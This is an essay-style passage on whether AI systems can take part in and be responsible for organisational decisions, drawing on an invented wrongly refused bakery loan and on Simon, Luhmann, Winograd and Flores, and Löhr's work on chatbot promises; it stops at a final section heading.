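# Can AI systems take full part in an organisation's decisions and bear responsibility for them?

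## What does it mean to take part in a decision and to be responsible for it?

In banks, hospitals, ministries and firms, one person rarely makes a decision alone. Someone gathers the facts, someone else summarises them or recommends a course of action, and a person with the authority to do so signs. A decision network is the set of linked contributions from people, rules and machines that produces such a decision. AI systems now supply many of these contributions, which raises the questions of whether such a system can be a participant in the network or only a tool that the participants use, and who is responsible for the resulting decisions. An early answer to both questions appears on a page of IBM training material from 1979. It begins "A computer can never be held accountable" and concludes that "a computer must never make a management decision".

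The evidence for the page is a photograph. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traced it to a Twitter post of February 2017, whose author later reported losing the original in a flood. An IBM archivist searched the company's collection several times and found nothing. This proves little, because branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. IBM now quotes the maxim as its own. Bonderud opens *AI decision-making*, an article on the company's website, with the maxim and credits it to a training manual, but does not draw its conclusion. Bonderud advises businesses to keep humans involved but finds no hard line between the decisions they may and may not give to AI.

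The maxim's premise is that a computer cannot be accountable, and its conclusion is that a computer must not make management decisions. The conclusion follows only with an unstated assumption, that whoever makes a decision must also be accountable for it. Someone who rejects that assumption can accept the premise without the conclusion. For example, *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) holds that nobody may assume an AI system to be a moral agent, but it still allows bureaucracies to use AI systems. It asks them to assign all responsibility for their results to humans, who need both room to decide and something to lose. Others might reject the premise, or accept the conclusion for a different reason, such as that the systems make too many mistakes, so the premise and the conclusion need separate tests.

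### A wrongly refused loan

In an invented case, a baker asks her bank for a loan to buy a second oven. An AI agent collects her accounts, tax returns, credit bureau record and some letters, and writes a two-page summary. The bureau's record shows a missed repayment three years ago. In one of the letters, the earlier lender admits that this entry was its own mistake, but the summary leaves the letter out. A scoring model then estimates how likely the baker is to repay, using figures that include the missed repayment. Her score falls just below the cut-off in the credit policy, which the bank's board has set. The policy allows a credit officer to override a low score by giving written grounds. The officer reads the summary, sees no grounds for an override and signs the refusal, although on the true facts the baker should have got the loan.

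Banks already work in roughly this way. In American Banker's *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions*, a former head of innovation at Santander praised TD's project as a controlled, document-heavy use in which a human still has to be accountable for the final decision. In McKinsey's *The future is agentic*, Deutsche Bank's chief risk officer said that agents can support basically any part of credit review that involves drafting.

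It is unclear what "the computer made the decision" would mean here. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) distinguishes between prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. The baker's score is a prediction. The summary contains no advice, but it has much the same effect as a recommendation on an officer who reads nothing else. The officer's signature is the decision, and the software that sends the refusal letter executes it.

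### Senses of "responsible"

The word "responsible" can describe several relations between the parties and the refusal. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) sorts them with a scheme adapted from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. The broadest sense in the scheme is causal: something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The missing letter, the low score, the cut-off and the signature were together sufficient for the refusal, and would not have been if any one of them were absent. So the agent, the model, the officer and the board all caused it, as did whoever made the false entry at the earlier lender. Even a storm can pass this test, so causing a harm does not by itself make someone deserve blame for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of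 a young child, who can bring about an outcome without meeting the general requirements for moral responsibility.

The duties of a role exist before anything goes wrong. The officer has a duty to look for grounds to override, and the board has a duty to set a sensible policy. Porter and colleagues hold that the agent has only a task, because it is neither a legal person nor a moral agent and so cannot owe anybody anything. By their criteria, an organisation has assigned a duty properly if the duty is clear, suits the context, is achievable with the support available and does not conflict with the person's other duties. If the bank shows its officer only summaries and expects sixty decisions a day, the officer cannot fulfil a duty to notice missing letters. Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021) observe in *Computer Says No* that employees who decide with the help of an algorithm often keep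 the final responsibility but have no say in whether the organisation uses it. They also report, from the management literature, that a manager can usually delegate the duty to perform a task but in most circumstances cannot delegate the duty to account for its being done well. On this view, the bank's head of lending could hand the summarising to an agent but would still have to account for the summaries.

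When the baker telephones to ask why, she raises the question of answerability, or whom she can properly ask for reasons. She will probably reach someone at the branch. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workplace AI in three domains, describes an arrangement in which the system had authority over the decision and workers had to explain it to customers. The branch employee is in a similar position. She can recite the policy, but she has no reasons of her own to give because she decided nothing. The officer does have good reasons (a low score and no grounds for an exception), but they do not explain the missing letter. If asked about the letter, the agent would answer fluently, but someone would still have to show that its answer described what led to the omission.

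Accountability adds a second party with some power. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public-administration scholar Mark Bovens defined it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens includes possible consequences because without them an actor merely hands over information. The consequences can be informal, and someone other than the forum can impose them. An ombudsman, for example, often has no power to punish and relies on others to act on what it exposes. Explaining oneself is thus one part of accountability, and the first of three steps in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*. If the branch employee can face no consequences, whatever the baker thinks of her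 explanation, she is answerable but not accountable to the baker. The bank is accountable when it explains the refusal to a financial ombudsman.

The IBM maxim mostly concerns accountability as an institutional arrangement. *Two Concepts of Accountability* separates this from the virtue people praise when they call an official "accountable". The maxim's premise looks less like a single claim when it is checked against each of Bovens's elements. The agent's software can log what it did, and an auditor can question the agent and judge its work. The obligation and the consequences are doubtful. The bank can correct the agent or switch it off, but it is far from obvious that the agent faces either in the way an officer faces dismissal. Bovens had officials and organisations in mind and does not settle this question.

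Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or undergo punishment. Porter and colleagues point out that no legal system treats AI systems as legal persons, whereas companies are legal persons in every jurisdiction relevant here. Liability can exist without moral fault, and it can fall on a party that took no step in the decision. An employer can have to pay for a wrong that its employee committed, and some offences and product claims require no fault. A party can also be at fault without being liable. A claim in negligence requires a duty of care, a breach of it, and harm that the breach caused and that lies within the scope of the duty. If the bank owed the baker no such duty over the summary, her claim fails, however careless the bank was.

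### The conditions for blame

Moral responsibility means being a fitting target of praise or blame. A person can be morally responsible without being accountable, or accountable without being morally responsible. *Responsibility and Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* argues for keeping the two distinct because accountability frameworks belong to particular institutions and work by rules, while praise and blame are everyday practices. For example, a bank officer might lose her bonus under the bank's rules even though nobody thinks she behaved badly.

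According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually hold that a person is morally responsible for what she did if and only if she meets two conditions. The control condition requires that she had suitable control over what she did. The epistemic condition requires that she knew, or should have known, what she was doing. This may include knowing the nature of the act, its moral significance, its likely consequences and the alternatives to it, though philosophers dispute whether she must know the alternatives.

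The officer knows that she is refusing a loan and that she could override the score, but she does not know that this refusal is a mistake. Her ignorance excuses her unless it is her own fault, which depends on what she did earlier. Suppose she could have opened the full file with one click, knew that summaries sometimes lost attachments, and did not look. Most philosophers would then allow that she may be to blame for the refusal because she did not look. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman saw a general problem in this reasoning. If she is to blame for not looking only when she was aware at the time that it was wrong, and the same holds for whatever explains any lack of awareness, then people are rarely to blame for anything. One reply is that she need not have been aware, as long as she could and should have been.

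Control is also hard to define. Porter and colleagues require that the person could in practice have chosen not to be a cause of the outcome. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that someone who acted for her own reasons can be responsible even if she could not have done otherwise, an argument set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Some philosophers go further and blame people for attitudes and omissions that were never under their control. The two conditions are the usual starting point, but philosophers disagree about exactly what each requires.

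Suppose instead that the bank ran a trial, which showed the agent dropping one attachment in twenty. The directors saw the figure, understood that some applicants would lose loans they should have had, and approved the policy without any check against the full file. They had both control and knowledge, so they are to blame, even though they never heard of the baker. The officer still has the duty to look for grounds, the branch employee still has to do the explaining, and the company bears any liability. Without the trial, it is much harder to find a person who had both control and knowledge. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, by Trystan Goetze on the Blog of the APA, describes how an automated loan decision can be one that no person controls and nobody can predict. Philosophers call the result a responsibility gap.

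### A scoring model and a language-model agent

So far the baker's case has involved two quite different machines. A scoring model takes a fixed list of inputs, such as income, existing debt and missed repayments, and returns a number. Its developers fitted it to the records of past borrowers. It cannot take a letter as input. Goetze gives the example of a student with no credit history who would qualify for a special offer. She can tell a human adviser that she is a student, but an automated system with no field for that fact cannot count it in her favour.

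A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how text continues. Developers make it into an agent by connecting it to tools and running it in a loop. The agent receives an instruction in ordinary language and produces a next step, perhaps a request to open a document or query the credit bureau. The software around it carries out the step and returns the result as text, and the cycle repeats until the summary is finished. Nobody specifies in advance which documents the agent will open or what it will include in the summary. It can read the lender's letter but also leave it out, an error that a scoring model can't make because it doesn't select information. If the baker writes in to object, the agent can process the objection and produce a different summary with an explanation.

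American bank regulators treat scoring models separately from generative and agentic AI. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three agencies revised together in 2026, sets no enforceable standards. One of the three, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, describes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and says the guidance does not cover them. The guidance can therefore apply to a bank's scoring model but not to the agent that summarises the file.

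### What makes a full participant

A contributor is a full participant in a decision network if it has four marks:

- It supplies decision premises, meaning facts, values or rules from which another part of the organisation decides.
- It holds recognised authority, so that others treat some of what it does as settling a matter.
- It gives reasons for its contributions and takes reasons from others.
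- It can enter into commitments that bind it afterwards.

People, too, can have some of these without the others. An outside surveyor who values the bakery supplies a premise, argues for it and has a contract to honour, but has no authority over the loan. The scoring model supplies a premise but cannot discuss it. If the board removed the officer's power to override, the score would settle every case below the cut-off, and the model would have something close to authority even though it could not give a reason. The agent supplies premises, and it also produces and responds to what look like reasons. Its authority is whatever the bank grants it. Darapaneni and colleagues divide such authority into the data an agent may reach, the inferences it may draw, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. Commitment is the hardest of the four to find in the agent. If it tells the baker that she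 will have an answer by Friday, that promise would seem to bind the bank, if it binds anyone.

Taking part in a decision is different from being responsible for it, as the directors who never saw the file show, but the third mark connects the two. R. Jay Wallace, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, thinks it is reasonable to hold someone accountable only if that person is at least a candidate for exchanging criticism and justification. An AI system that could really take part in such an exchange would be closer to both participation and responsibility. A system that only produces text resembling one might pass for a participant in the bank's daily work and still not be an appropriate target of blame.

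The maxim forbids a computer to make the decision. In these terms, it bars the computer from holding authority but not from supplying premises. The bank in the example obeys the maxim, since a human signs every refusal. But the officer had only the agent's summary, which left out the letter that should have changed her mind. Organisation theorists call this uncertainty absorption, where a conclusion is passed on without the evidence behind it and the people who receive it treat the matter as settled.

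## Where in an organisation is a decision made?

The bank's records show a single decision in the baker's case, the credit officer's, with her signature and a date. The American social scientist Herbert Simon thought that this view of organisations misses most of the decisions made in them. Simon (1997) argued in *Administrative Behavior*, first published in 1947, that people make decisions throughout an organisation, just as they carry out work throughout it. In a battle, the machine gunner fights, but the major probably affects the outcome more because he has chosen the gunner's position and objective. On Simon's view, people who never carry out an organisation's work themselves take part in it to the extent that they influence the decisions of those who do.

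### The premises behind a signature

Simon analysed decisions by their premises, which he divided into factual premises, about how things are, and value premises, about what ought to be. A city planning a new street needs to know how long each type of paving lasts and what it costs. It also has to decide how to weigh fast traffic against safety, and which taxpayers should pay. The final decision depends on all of these premises, and different people usually supply them. Simon noted that knowledge is easier to combine than manual skill. An organisation can often combine a lawyer's knowledge with an engineer's, but a workshop usually cannot combine one worker's sharp eye with another's steady hand.

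A factual premise can be false. *Herbert A. Simon* (Simonsen, 1994) quotes Simon's definition of "fact", which covers any statement about what is the case, "however conjectural". The claim that the baker missed a repayment is therefore a factual premise of the refusal, even though he never missed one.

The cut-off is mainly a value premise, since it fixes how many good borrowers the bank will turn away to avoid one bad loan, even if the board has never discussed it in those terms. Simon described a similar case, a recreation department whose head never compares its several aims. If its programme emphasises athletics for adolescent boys, that aim has a certain weight in practice, whatever the head had in mind.

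The officer adds one premise, that there are no grounds for an override, and she took even that from the summary. She alone signed the refusal, but the earlier lender, the credit bureau, the AI agent, the developers of the scoring model and the board all supplied some of its premises.

Organisations arrange this deliberately. Simon wrote that an organisation takes over part of each member's freedom to decide. It gives her a function, determines who may make further decisions for her, and limits her choices so that they fit with other people's. By his definition, which Simonsen also quotes, a superior has authority when a subordinate makes it a general rule to let the superior's decisions guide her own, without asking each time whether they are wise. The officer treats the board's cut-off this way, as the bank expects her to. She may come to treat the agent's summaries the same way, although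 nobody at the bank told her to defer to them. Simon was describing a relation between people, so the agent would not have authority in his strict sense, but the effect on her decisions would be much the same.

According to *Making Choices Rational* (Meyer and Werner, 2024), Simon described behaviour in organisations as "a complex network of decisional processes", but still held that individuals, rather than the network, make the decisions. In his account, the organisation gives them information and connects one person's decisions to another's. The paper contrasts this view with Robert Burgelman's study of the chip maker Intel, where strategy changed long before managers formally decided to change it.

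Something similar could happen at the bank. Suppose officers overrode one in ten low scores when the agent was new, and two years later they override almost none. The policy still allows overrides, and no one decided to end them, but an applicant below the cut-off is hardly better off than if the board had abolished them. As Simon could reply, the change consists of many small decisions by officers, but none of those officers chose the change itself.

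In Simon's account, the supplier of a premise need not be human. Simon helped found AI research, and Meyer and Werner report that he thought people and machines could carry out the same decision rules.

### What the officer can no longer check

Simon argues that people have limited time and knowledge, so they decide from a simplified picture of the situation and accept an option that is good enough. In an organisation, somebody else often prepares that picture. A bank's staff would save nobody any work if they passed all their evidence to the person who signs, so they pass on conclusions instead. In *Organizations*, Simon and March (1958) used the term uncertainty absorption for passing on a conclusion without its evidence. In the baker's case this happens at least four times, the first time outside the bank.

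| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What the result no longer shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The earlier lender reports to the bureau | The lender's payment records | One missed repayment | That the lender made a mistake |
| The agent writes its summary | Accounts, tax returns, bureau record, letters | Two pages | That a letter contradicts the bureau record |
| The model calculates a score | A fixed list of figures | One number | How far the score depends on a single false entry |
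| The officer signs | Summary, score and cut-off | A refusal | That she never saw the letters |

The officer can still see that the score is below the cut-off and that the summary mentions no grounds for an override that the policy would accept. She cannot tell from these documents whether the borrower missed a repayment. The summary reports a missed repayment, and a low score is what one would expect from a borrower who had missed one, but both documents rely on the same bureau entry, so their agreement adds no evidence.

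She might have found the letter in a few minutes if she had been given the whole file. The summary gives her no reason to look for it, because a well-written text seems complete even when it leaves something out. She could ask the agent whether any document disputes the bureau's record, and it might well find the letter, but she would first need a reason to ask that about this applicant.

A human assistant could have left out the letter too. But the officer would probably learn within a year or two what a particular assistant tends to overlook, and in a bank with twenty assistants, each would overlook different things. If one agent summarises every file, a fault in how it handles attachments can affect all the bank's applicants. That also makes the fault easier to find, provided someone compares a sample of summaries with the full files.

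The last row of the table concerns people later in the process. The branch employee who takes the baker's call sees a refusal with an officer's name on it and would naturally assume that the officer had read the file.

### Decisions as communications

Simon looked for decisions in what individuals do, while the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann looked for them in communication between people. Luhmann took the term "decision premise" from Simon, but Lukas (2022), in *Programmiertes Entscheiden*, finds that its meaning changed when he adopted it. Simon wanted an empirical account of human behaviour that he could model in software, whereas Luhmann built his theory on the example of legal decisions.

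Grothe-Hammer (2022) explains in *The Communicative Constitution of the World* that a communication, in Luhmann's theory, has three elements: someone utters something, the utterance has some content, and someone else understands that a person has expressed something. Communication still occurs if the listener gets the speaker's meaning wrong, but not if someone talks to a wall. A decision is a communication that presents one option as selected and, openly or by implication, other options as rejected. "We are hiring Anna" is a decision if the listener understands that the firm could have hired someone else.

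A decision invites objections because it shows what else was possible. A group of friends can ignore a decision they dislike. In an organisation, ignoring a decision can itself count as a decision, and so can arriving late for work, if someone makes an issue of it. Luhmann concluded that organisations consist of decisions, each of which calls for further ones. Some serve as premises for many later decisions, and he sorted these into communication channels (who reports to whom), personnel (who holds which post) and programmes (rules and goals).

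On this theory, there is a decision because the baker, or a colleague who opens the file, understands that the bank has refused a loan it could have granted. The decision is not an event in the officer's mind that she then records by signing, so the refusal counts as a decision even if she was thinking about something else when she signed.

### How an algorithm's output becomes a decision

Grothe-Hammer's *Die De-Organisation von Organisation?*, a paper from the German Sociological Association's 2018 congress, applied this theory to algorithms that replace human decision-makers. It starts from the usual definition of a decision as an individual's choice between alternatives. An algorithm's output follows from its input or from a random draw. A learning algorithm changes its rules over time, so the same input may later lead to a different output, but at any one moment the input still determines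 the result. The algorithm could not have selected anything else, so it does not choose, and "algorithmic decisions" are not decisions under this definition.

Grothe-Hammer took the argument further, because researchers and the public plainly treat such outputs as decisions. Luhmann's definition can account for this, since it requires only that somebody understands a communication as a choice, whatever goes on inside the decision-maker. An algorithm can be an intermediary in such a communication by combining many earlier human statements, such as search queries, image labels and data entries, into a new one that none of those people made. When a person reads the result as a selection that could have turned out differently, a decision has occurred, which Grothe-Hammer calls a virtual decision. The result really could have been different, because people might have entered other things.

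In the baker's case, the earlier statements include the lender's false entry and the repayment records of many strangers, and the model turns them into a number. A number alone presents no alternatives, but an officer who compares it with a cut-off and reads "below" as "refuse" has understood it as a choice between alternatives. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, which treated a credit score as a decision where lenders draw strongly on it.

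A decision implies that someone made a choice, so people look for someone to hold responsible, and organisations sometimes settle on a person who had hardly anything to do with it. Grothe-Hammer thought it made little sense to hold the algorithm responsible, because it is a determined system, and that programmers can rarely answer for what a learning algorithm produces. In practice, the organisation has to answer for it. In 2015, a racist search term in Google Maps led users to the White House while Barack Obama was president. According to Grothe-Hammer, people outside Google had trained the algorithm to make this connection through what they entered. No Google employee had selected the result, and the people who read it were also outsiders, but Google apologised and switched off some of the service's functions.

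This is the "de-organisation" in the paper's title. The organisation's part in such a decision shrinks to designing the algorithm and choosing where to use it. If the organisation bought the algorithm from another company, it may only be able to correct the algorithm's outputs afterwards. Other people still treat the organisation as if it had made the decision itself.

### Does a determined output rule out a choice?

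Whether an algorithm ever chooses depends on what counts as choosing. Simon used "choice" and "decision" for any process, conscious or not, that narrows many physically possible actions down to the one a person carries out. A typist who hits the right key by reflex has made a choice in this sense. Simon was writing about people, but nothing in his definition requires an ability that only people have. The baker's agent could have produced a summary that mentioned the letter, and some process led it to produce one without it.

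Grothe-Hammer also requires that the algorithm could have selected a different output. If this means a different output from the same input and internal state, people may fail the test too, because nobody has shown that human brains can pass it. In the later chapter, Grothe-Hammer writes that people behave "neither deterministically nor randomly but contingently", because they can always act differently from what others expect. But the 2018 paper accepts that even the programmers of a learning algorithm cannot predict its outputs, so unpredictability can't be what separates people from algorithms.

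The 2018 paper also considers employees who work under strict if–then rules. Grothe-Hammer argues that they still make decisions, because people often break such rules, sometimes to the organisation's benefit. This is a good reason to think that the organisation's rules do not determine what its employees do, though something else might. If the bank instructs the agent to report every document that bears on the baker's credit and the agent leaves one out, it too has broken the bank's rule.

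A language model's output is random only within a narrow range. The model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software around it usually draws one of them by chance. The draw may settle which of two phrasings appears in the summary, but the file, the instructions and the model's training have already made most continuations extremely unlikely. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether choice is possible in a deterministic world. Some, such as Christian List, hold that an agent can have real alternatives even if physics fixes every event.

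None of this proves that the agent chooses, but Grothe-Hammer's main conclusion does not depend on whether it does. On Luhmann's definition, the score becomes a decision through how people understand it, whether or not the model chose anything. Grothe-Hammer also argues, less convincingly, that holding an algorithm responsible makes little sense because it is a determined system. That conclusion may well be right, but it needs a different reason, such as the algorithm having nothing to lose.

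### Responsibility without accountability

In *Algorithmic responsibility without accountability*, Besio, Fedtke and colleagues (2025) use another of Luhmann's distinctions. For Luhmann, someone takes responsibility by absorbing uncertainty, and is accountable if others can make them answer for an error. Besio and colleagues argue that data-intensive algorithms take responsibility because they absorb uncertainty in organisations' decisions, but that nobody can hold them accountable for errors.

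The newer article, which Grothe-Hammer wrote with four co-authors, differs from the 2018 paper mostly in its terms, though it may look like a reversal. The 2018 paper placed responsibility with the organisation, but it used "responsibility" to mean having to justify a decision and bear its consequences, which is close to what the newer article calls accountability.

In Luhmann's sense, the agent takes responsibility for the summary, because the officer can work from it without reading the file, and the scoring model takes responsibility for the score. Besio and colleagues write that responsibility is then fragmented across people and technology, with much controversy over who is accountable. At the bank, the officer might blame the summary, the head of lending might point to the officer's signature, and the software supplier might cite the contract.

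Besio and colleagues add that such mismatches can affect trust within an organisation and its capacity to innovate. This might happen if an officer who expects to answer for omissions she cannot see starts opening every file herself. She would be acting sensibly, but the bank would then gain very little from the agent.

The IBM maxim rests on the assumption that whoever makes a decision must also be accountable for it. If Besio and colleagues are right, organisations that use these algorithms already separate decision-making from accountability, at least for the part of a decision that involves settling what the evidence shows. Requiring a human to sign does not reunite them, because the person who signs may have settled very little.

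Luhmann's sense of responsibility is much weaker than moral responsibility. A smoke alarm turns a sensor reading into a conclusion, and people leave the building without first looking for a fire. The alarm has absorbed uncertainty, but nobody would praise or blame it. Absorbing uncertainty requires neither the control nor the knowledge that philosophers usually require for blame. *Responsibility and Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* uses "responsibility" to refer to praise and blame, so a reader could easily think it disagrees with Besio and colleagues about whether algorithms can be responsible.

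### A programme instead of a tool or an agent

In *When Programmes Disagree About Programmes*, Roth and Lien (2026) propose a different place for AI in Luhmann's theory. They would treat it as a decision programme and drop the usual choice between tool and agent. A decision programme structures in advance which decisions an organisation can make. It can be conditional ("if the score is below the cut-off, refuse") or purposive ("keep losses on small loans low").

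Roth and Lien's illustration is a discussion of poetry between two language models, which also gave an earlier draft its title, *Romancing the programmes*. They gave ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 a poem written as a short computer program. The program defines an empty object called "love", throws it as an error and crashes because nothing in the code handles the error. Both models first read the poem as being about overwhelming emotion. Roth and Lien then passed each model's replies to the other. Gemini came to describe the crash as a sacrifice for the sake of feeling, while ChatGPT described a program that had no means of surviving. Further replies did not bring the two readings closer, and the models settled into opposing roles, one humanist and one formalist.

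This exchange is slight evidence about language models, and Roth and Lien do not present it as a test. They did not control the models' settings or repeat the exchange systematically, they chose which replies to pass on, and they introduced Luhmann's concepts into the conversation themselves. Both models' replies affirmed that those concepts described what had happened, but Roth and Lien give this little weight because a language model's replies may simply match the views of the person addressing it. The exchange illustrates how programmes that respond to each other could fail to converge.

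A second example in *When Programmes Disagree About Programmes* is closer to the baker's case. One organisation's credit-scoring programme can shape the decision programmes of many other organisations, which adapt to the scores they expect. The whole sequence may then produce an outcome that no single step determined. Roth and Lien therefore think managers have to ask how the organisation observes and governs the connections between its programmes and those of others, as well as whether there is a human "in the loop".

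Grothe-Hammer argues that an output becomes a decision only when a person understands it as one. If the bank let a low score trigger the refusal letter automatically, the decision would then occur only when the baker read it. This is odd, because the bank would already have closed her file. Roth and Lien, by contrast, leave open whether connected programmes could communicate without a person to understand the output. They would require at least that later operations refer selectively to earlier outputs and that stable expectations form between the programmes.

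The idea of a decision programme suits the scoring model better than the agent. The score and the cut-off together work as a conditional programme, which the board adopted. The agent's instructions are also a programme, but they do not tell it to omit a lender's admission of error. If the agent selected documents by a rule, nobody at the bank adopted that rule, and probably nobody could write it down. The agent does have the place of a programme in the organisation, since it determines which facts reach the officer in case after case, but calling it one suggests more deliberate control than the bank has.

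The agent can have this place without being a member of the bank or an agent in the philosophical sense of something that acts for reasons of its own. Its contribution was still decisive, because the baker would probably have got her loan if the summary had mentioned the letter. But a faulty scanner that skipped the same page would have done her just as much harm, and nobody would consider the scanner a member of the bank. Even a large influence on a decision does not alone show that a system belongs to the organisation or acts for reasons.

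## Can an AI system hold a member's place in an organisation?

A bank can expect its credit officer to keep a commitment, which it cannot expect of a scanner. If she says she will finish a file by Thursday, her colleagues plan around that, and they can complain to her if she forgets. Fernando Flores and the computer scientist Terry Winograd built a theory of organisations on exchanges like this one. In *The Other Side of Language*, Denning describes Flores's view of an organisation as a network of commitments that people create and fulfil through conversation. Flores and Winograd's book *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986) concludes that a computer can never enter human discourse as a participant.

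### Requests, promises and declarations

The theory starts from the observation that people do things by speaking. *A Language/Action Perspective on the Design of Cooperative Work* (Winograd, 1987) uses the philosopher John Searle's five kinds of speech act. An assertion commits the speaker to something being true, a directive tries to get the hearer to do something, and a commissive, such as a promise, commits the speaker to a future action. A declaration makes something the case ("I pronounce you husband and wife"), and an expressive, such as an apology, expresses a state of mind. A speech act depends less on the words used than on how the parties understand it, so a nod can be a promise.

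Suppose the baker buys a £400 mixer from a catering supplier and it arrives broken. She asks for a refund. The supplier can agree, refuse or make a counter-offer, such as a replacement. If it agrees, it has made a promise with what Winograd calls conditions of satisfaction, perhaps £400 in her account by Friday. When the supplier later reports that it has paid, the baker either declares herself satisfied or says that the money has not arrived, in which case the promise is still open. Winograd calls this sequence a conversation for action and regards such conversations as the main way organisations coordinate their work.

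Simon looks at the premises from which people decide, whereas Flores, Graves and colleagues look at the requests and promises managers make in order to act together. In *Computer Systems and the Design of Organizational Interaction*, they criticised the designers of office software for treating management as either handling information or making decisions, and argued that managers need information only because they have to act. Denning gives an example from a research institute he ran. Its scientists thought they owed their sponsors discoveries, at no particular time, while the sponsors thought they were owed specific results by specific dates. Denning sent the sponsors more brochures and reports, which hardly helped, because the two sides had different ideas of what the scientists had promised. Most of the trouble ended once they discussed the difference.

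Flores's company sold a mail program based on the theory, called The Coordinator. A user who wanted something chose "Request" from a menu, wrote a message and could set dates for a reply and for completion. The recipient's menu then offered "Promise", "Counter-offer" and "Decline". The program did not try to understand the message. Winograd notes that "Noon?" could be a complete request between two people who often have lunch together. Users stated what kind of act they were performing, and the program recorded it and tracked what was due. According to Denning, nearly half a million copies were in use by 1990. Denning warns against confusing this tracking with the commitments themselves, which only the human users could make.

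### Can an AI agent promise a refund?

Winograd and Flores's case against computers as participants can be set out in four premises:

1. Organisations work through commitments that their participants make to one another.
2. Something that cannot make commitments is therefore not a participant.
3. To make a commitment, one must be able to be responsible for the action one has committed to.
4. A computer cannot be responsible in this way.

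The course notes *Creativity And Commitment* quote the conclusion that a computer "can never enter into a commitment", with the one qualification that it can convey the commitments of its designers.

Now suppose an AI agent handles the supplier's correspondence. It reads the baker's complaint, looks up her order and replies, "I'm sorry about the mixer. You will have your £400 back by Friday." The baker orders another mixer the same day, counting on the money.

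The credit officer's reliance on the reply supports the first premise. The second premise is too strong, because a contributor can take part in some ways and not in others. The bank's AI agent supplies facts that the officer uses to make her decision, whether or not it can promise her anything. The argument can therefore show at most that a computer cannot be a full participant.

The fourth premise has two possible grounds, and one of them is weaker now than when Winograd and Flores proposed it. They thought a program could deal only with the objects and properties its programmer had set out in advance. Their example was DOCTOR, an early program that imitated a therapist by matching patterns in what people typed. If someone typed "I am swallowing poison", it would ask how long they had been doing so. They did not think learning would help if it only adjusted numerical weights within a structure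 a programmer had already fixed. The course notes include the question of whether this still holds for more recent methods, and for a language model it mostly doesn't. If the baker adds that she has a wedding cake to deliver in the morning, the agent can suggest sending a replacement by courier that evening, although nobody wrote a rule about wedding cakes. In any case, narrow understanding does not prevent anyone from promising. For example, a new shop assistant who knows only the refund procedure can still promise a refund.

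The other ground is responsibility itself. Suppose the money the agent promised doesn't arrive by Friday. The baker writes again, and the agent apologises and makes a new promise. It has no money of its own and no job to lose, and the supplier may have switched to another company's model on Wednesday. The supplier could give it a list of open promises to check every morning, and it might then keep more of them than an overworked clerk would. But reliable performance is not the same as commitment. A bank's standing order can pay a tenant's rent every month for ten years, but the tenant still owes the rent.

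### Who owes the baker £400?

Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, starts from the same difficulty but draws a different conclusion. People have only ordinary words, such as "say", "promise" and "apologise", for what a chatbot does, and these words normally imply that the speaker owes something to a particular hearer. Someone who tells a friend that the bank is open on Sundays owes it to that friend, not to the public, to be right. If a chatbot's promise fails, the user looks for whoever owes her an explanation. The chatbot does not seem able to owe anything, and Löhr argues that in many cases no human or company owes her an explanation either, which leaves a "speech act responsibility gap".

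Löhr's main example is an imagined household assistant, "Alexa 2.0", which spends its first year learning its owner's habits. The owner asks it to turn the oven on at six and comes home to cold food. Amazon's technicians find no defect, because a product that is still learning is expected to make mistakes. Amazon did not control this failure and could not have predicted it, so Löhr thinks it would be wrong to hold the company responsible. Löhr prefers to conclude that some chatbots are responsible in a broader sense than the usual one. The only alternative left is that they do not really speak, and people have no words for what they do.

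The main alternative treats a chatbot as a proxy. Löhr quotes the philosopher Philip Nickel, who finds it "absurd" to hold a computer accountable for a promise and places the responsibility with persons or companies, or with nobody. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel say that such systems perform speech acts on behalf of the engineers who designed them. The supplier is a natural party to hold responsible for the baker's refund, but engineers at an AI company would be an odd choice, since they have never heard of the supplier's mixers.

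Human employees commit their employers in this way every day. A shop assistant who says "you'll have your money by Friday" commits the shop, not herself, to paying. Her promise may bind the shop even if she has misread its refund policy, provided the shop has let customers believe she can speak for it. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a Canadian tribunal likewise held the airline responsible for what its chatbot had told a passenger.

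Löhr accepts the proxy account for purchases. If a user orders chocolate through Alexa and receives socks, Amazon owes her an apology. The case of the baker's refund is much more like this one than the case of the cold oven. The owner of Alexa 2.0 had at least read in the manual that the device would make mistakes, whereas the baker had not agreed to accept any. The supplier cannot predict everything its agent will write, but the same is true of what a new employee will say. A trainee's inexperience might excuse her to her manager, but the customer can still expect the shop to keep its word.

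The proxy account leaves out that a human assistant who promises a refund also commits herself to some extent, at least to being honest about it. If she knew that the shop never paid refunds, the baker could resent her as well as the shop. When the agent makes the same promise, the supplier owes the money, but no other person has given their word. That difference may matter little when the refund is only £400.

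Who answers for an AI system's statements matters more inside an organisation. Suppose the bank's agent tells the credit officer that a file contains nothing unusual. On the proxy account, the bank would be assuring its own officer that the file is in order. A colleague who had written the summary would be responsible to her for its accuracy, and she could ask him about it. When the agent writes it, the person best placed to take that responsibility is the head of lending, who chose to use the agent. He can reasonably assure her that its summaries are good enough on the whole, but he has not read this one. An AI system can therefore convey an organisation's commitments to customers fairly well, but when it replaces a colleague, some of the commitments between members disappear.

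### Why competence does not make anyone a director

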